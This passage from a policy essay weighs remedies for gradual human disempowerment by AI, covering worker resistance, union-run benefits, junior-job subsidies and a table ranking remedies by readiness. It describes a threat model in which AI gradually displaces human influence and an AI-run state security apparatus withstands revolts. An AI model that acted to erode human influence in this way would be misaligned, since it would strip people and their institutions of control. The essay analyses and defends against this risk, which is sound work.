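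The model is therefore no basis for choosing between remedies. Protecting the budgets of audit offices and long-term planning bodies may still be sensible, and a legislature could do it. Sahoo also suggests comparing how long experts stay in these bodies with how long they stay in agencies that respond to crises, which is a useful indicator.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes a similar omission. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and revolts. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be highly skilled and therefore better able to organise. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United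 States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

Jedlička is right that these mechanisms need more attention, and they matter for choosing remedies because they involve actors, such as unions, that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss. But resistance doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered resistance, and thought a state with AI-run security forces might withstand it. Jedlička acknowledges that his framework isn't yet a systematic procedure for building scenarios. It doesn't specify when people would organise or when they would win, so we can't use it to estimate how much protection resistance would provide.

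### Jobs as a nearer-term route

Workers can organise most effectively while employers still need them, which makes labour policy a more immediate way to protect human influence. In a small example, the Writers Guild of America could win limits on AI through its 2023 strike because studios still needed writers. Ramamurti writes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that the resulting agreement barred studios from using AI to generate original content in place of human writers or from requiring writers to use it.

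Other proposals would extend some of this power to people without a union. Commonplace's *Breaking AI’s Black Box* proposes that companies with at least 500 employees notify and consult their workers before introducing AI that affects wages, hours or conditions, and give a written decision that considers their concerns. Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs are in contact with an organisation that can represent them. Unlike a payment from the state, this addresses influence as well as income. Commonplace's proposal is easier to adopt, but employers could consult workers and then ignore them.

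In *Betting on Humans* (2026), Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht and former White House AI adviser Dean Ball start from uncertainty about whether AI will end most human work or create new kinds. They point out that policy helps determine the outcome, for example when the tax system makes it cheaper to pay for an AI agent than a worker. Their easier recommendations are to tax labour and AI equally, improve retraining, and collect better data, though they are sceptical of retraining in practice. They don't think these will be enough, so they also propose a more difficult bet, temporary subsidies for junior workers' jobs.

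The subsidy is meant to preserve the jobs in which juniors become experienced staff. If a junior costs an employer $60,000 a year and AI does the same work for $45,000, a subsidy of $15,000 makes the junior equally attractive. If the price of the AI falls to $10,000, the subsidy has to rise to $50,000. The measure becomes more expensive as AI improves, like the limits that Kulveit and colleagues call stopgaps. It is worthwhile only if experienced people remain valuable. An employer who keeps a junior for the subsidy has little need of them, so a strike would achieve little, and the job would depend on the state much as a cash payment does.

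Leicht and Ball oppose measures that freeze the labour market, including bans on automation, job guarantees and compulsory reviews before layoffs. They cite research, notably by the economist Philippe Aghion, which finds that strict employment protection reduces innovation and makes it harder for new firms to start. Their position conflicts with the second group of remedies, since a rule that reserves decisions for people also protects particular jobs. The conflict is smaller in public offices such as courts and benefits agencies, where the reason for keeping people is accountability rather than employment.

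Their subsidy has critics. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects to helping a particular group before anyone knows who will lose their job. Legislators might choose to help early-career workers, then discover that mid-career workers needed it more. The article recommends improving unemployment insurance, which helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs. This is a safer way to protect incomes, but it does nothing to keep people in positions where others depend on them.

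This route is further along politically than the others. Brookings, a US think tank, notes that elected officials and candidates already support some of the current proposals, which range from more generous unemployment insurance to public wealth funds. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht predicts that both parties will feel they have to act in 2027, after seeing how much voters cared about AI in the midterms. He prefers to pay for the transition with corporate income tax rather than a tax on AI use. In *AI & Jobs*, however, he warns that existing ideas fail on either technical merit or political viability, and that political operatives will supply their own if experts have nothing better.

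### A ranking by readiness

This ranking is based on how soon a named actor could take a verifiable step. It does not account for how much the step would reduce the risk, which nobody has estimated well for any of these remedies.

| Rank | Remedy | Actor | Action | Indicator | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measurement | Statistics offices and AI companies | Survey unsupervised AI spending; publish studies of chatbot use | Regular, comparable figures | A threshold that obliges someone to respond |
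| 2 | Labour measures | Legislatures and unions | Tax labour and AI equally; require consultation; improve unemployment insurance | Whether workers win changes to employers' plans | Workers' leverage once employers no longer need them |
| 3 | Limits on AI's influence | Legislatures and public agencies | Require real human review; deny AI legal personhood | How often reviewers overrule AI | Penalties and agreements that hold as AI becomes more valuable |
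| 4 | Interoperability and a duty of loyalty to users | Legislatures | Open models to competing versions; test assistants for conflicts of interest | Use of independent versions | Evidence that this shifts power to users |
| 5 | AI representatives for everyone | AI developers, then governments | Build them and pay for access | Whether they win disputes with better-equipped opponents | Equal computing power, and cooperation between representatives |
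| 6 | System-wide alignment | Researchers and funders | Define a goal and test theories of it | None agreed | The goal itself |

Measurement is the most actionable remedy because people can start without new laws or agreement on the threat, and the data would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Labour measures rank above limits on AI mainly because some people already want them for other reasons. Voters who have never heard of gradual disempowerment may still worry about their jobs. Limits on AI could easily rank higher than labour measures for public agencies, where the US government already requires human oversight of high-impact AI.

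Representatives rank low because the technology isn't ready and the main dispute about their effect is unresolved. System-wide alignment ranks last because it has a more basic problem, which is that even a willing, well-funded government wouldn't know what to do. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that limits on AI will only delay disempowerment, these two remedies deserve more research than their ranks suggest, because something has to replace those limits when they fail.
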